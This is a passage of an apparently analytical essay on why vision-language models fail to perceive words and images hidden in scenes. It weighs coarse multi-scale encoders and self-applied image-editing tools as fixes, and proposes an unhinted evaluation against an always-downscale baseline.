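Newer encoders often accept pictures at or near their original resolution. This should help with small print and distant objects, but it also preserves the fine detail that interferes with recognizing hidden patterns. The Qwen models do this, and even Qwen3-VL-235B read only 4.4% of the characters that Tu and colleagues hid in realistic scenes.

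Adding a coarse view inside the model is more promising, if the view is coarse enough. LLaVA-1.5-HD already encodes a shrunken copy alongside its detailed tiles, but that copy is 224 pixels wide. In *SemVink*, the hidden content became legible only at 128 pixels or less. A multi-scale encoder for this problem would need at least one much coarser level, and probably several, for the same reason that Tu and colleagues needed three copies. It would also have to learn from pictures in which the coarse level matters, because training would not otherwise teach it to use that level.

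A model with image-editing tools could in principle shrink or blur a picture itself. It would do this only when it saw a reason to, which would avoid processing every upload four or seven times. But it would see no reason to edit a pleasant village scene, even one that contained a hidden word. Some models did better on Decoy Font after a hint, but a moderation system has nobody to give it one. Cropping, the most common tool, enlarges one region, which helps with a tiny emblem on a phone screen but removes the surroundings needed to read a hidden word.

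A fair test of such a model would mix hidden-image illusions with many more ordinary photographs and give no hint that any illusions were present. It would measure how often the model made a coarse copy, what it then identified, and how many false reports it made. The natural baseline would be a rule that always makes one coarse copy, since this takes little computation and does not depend on the model recognizing when one is needed.
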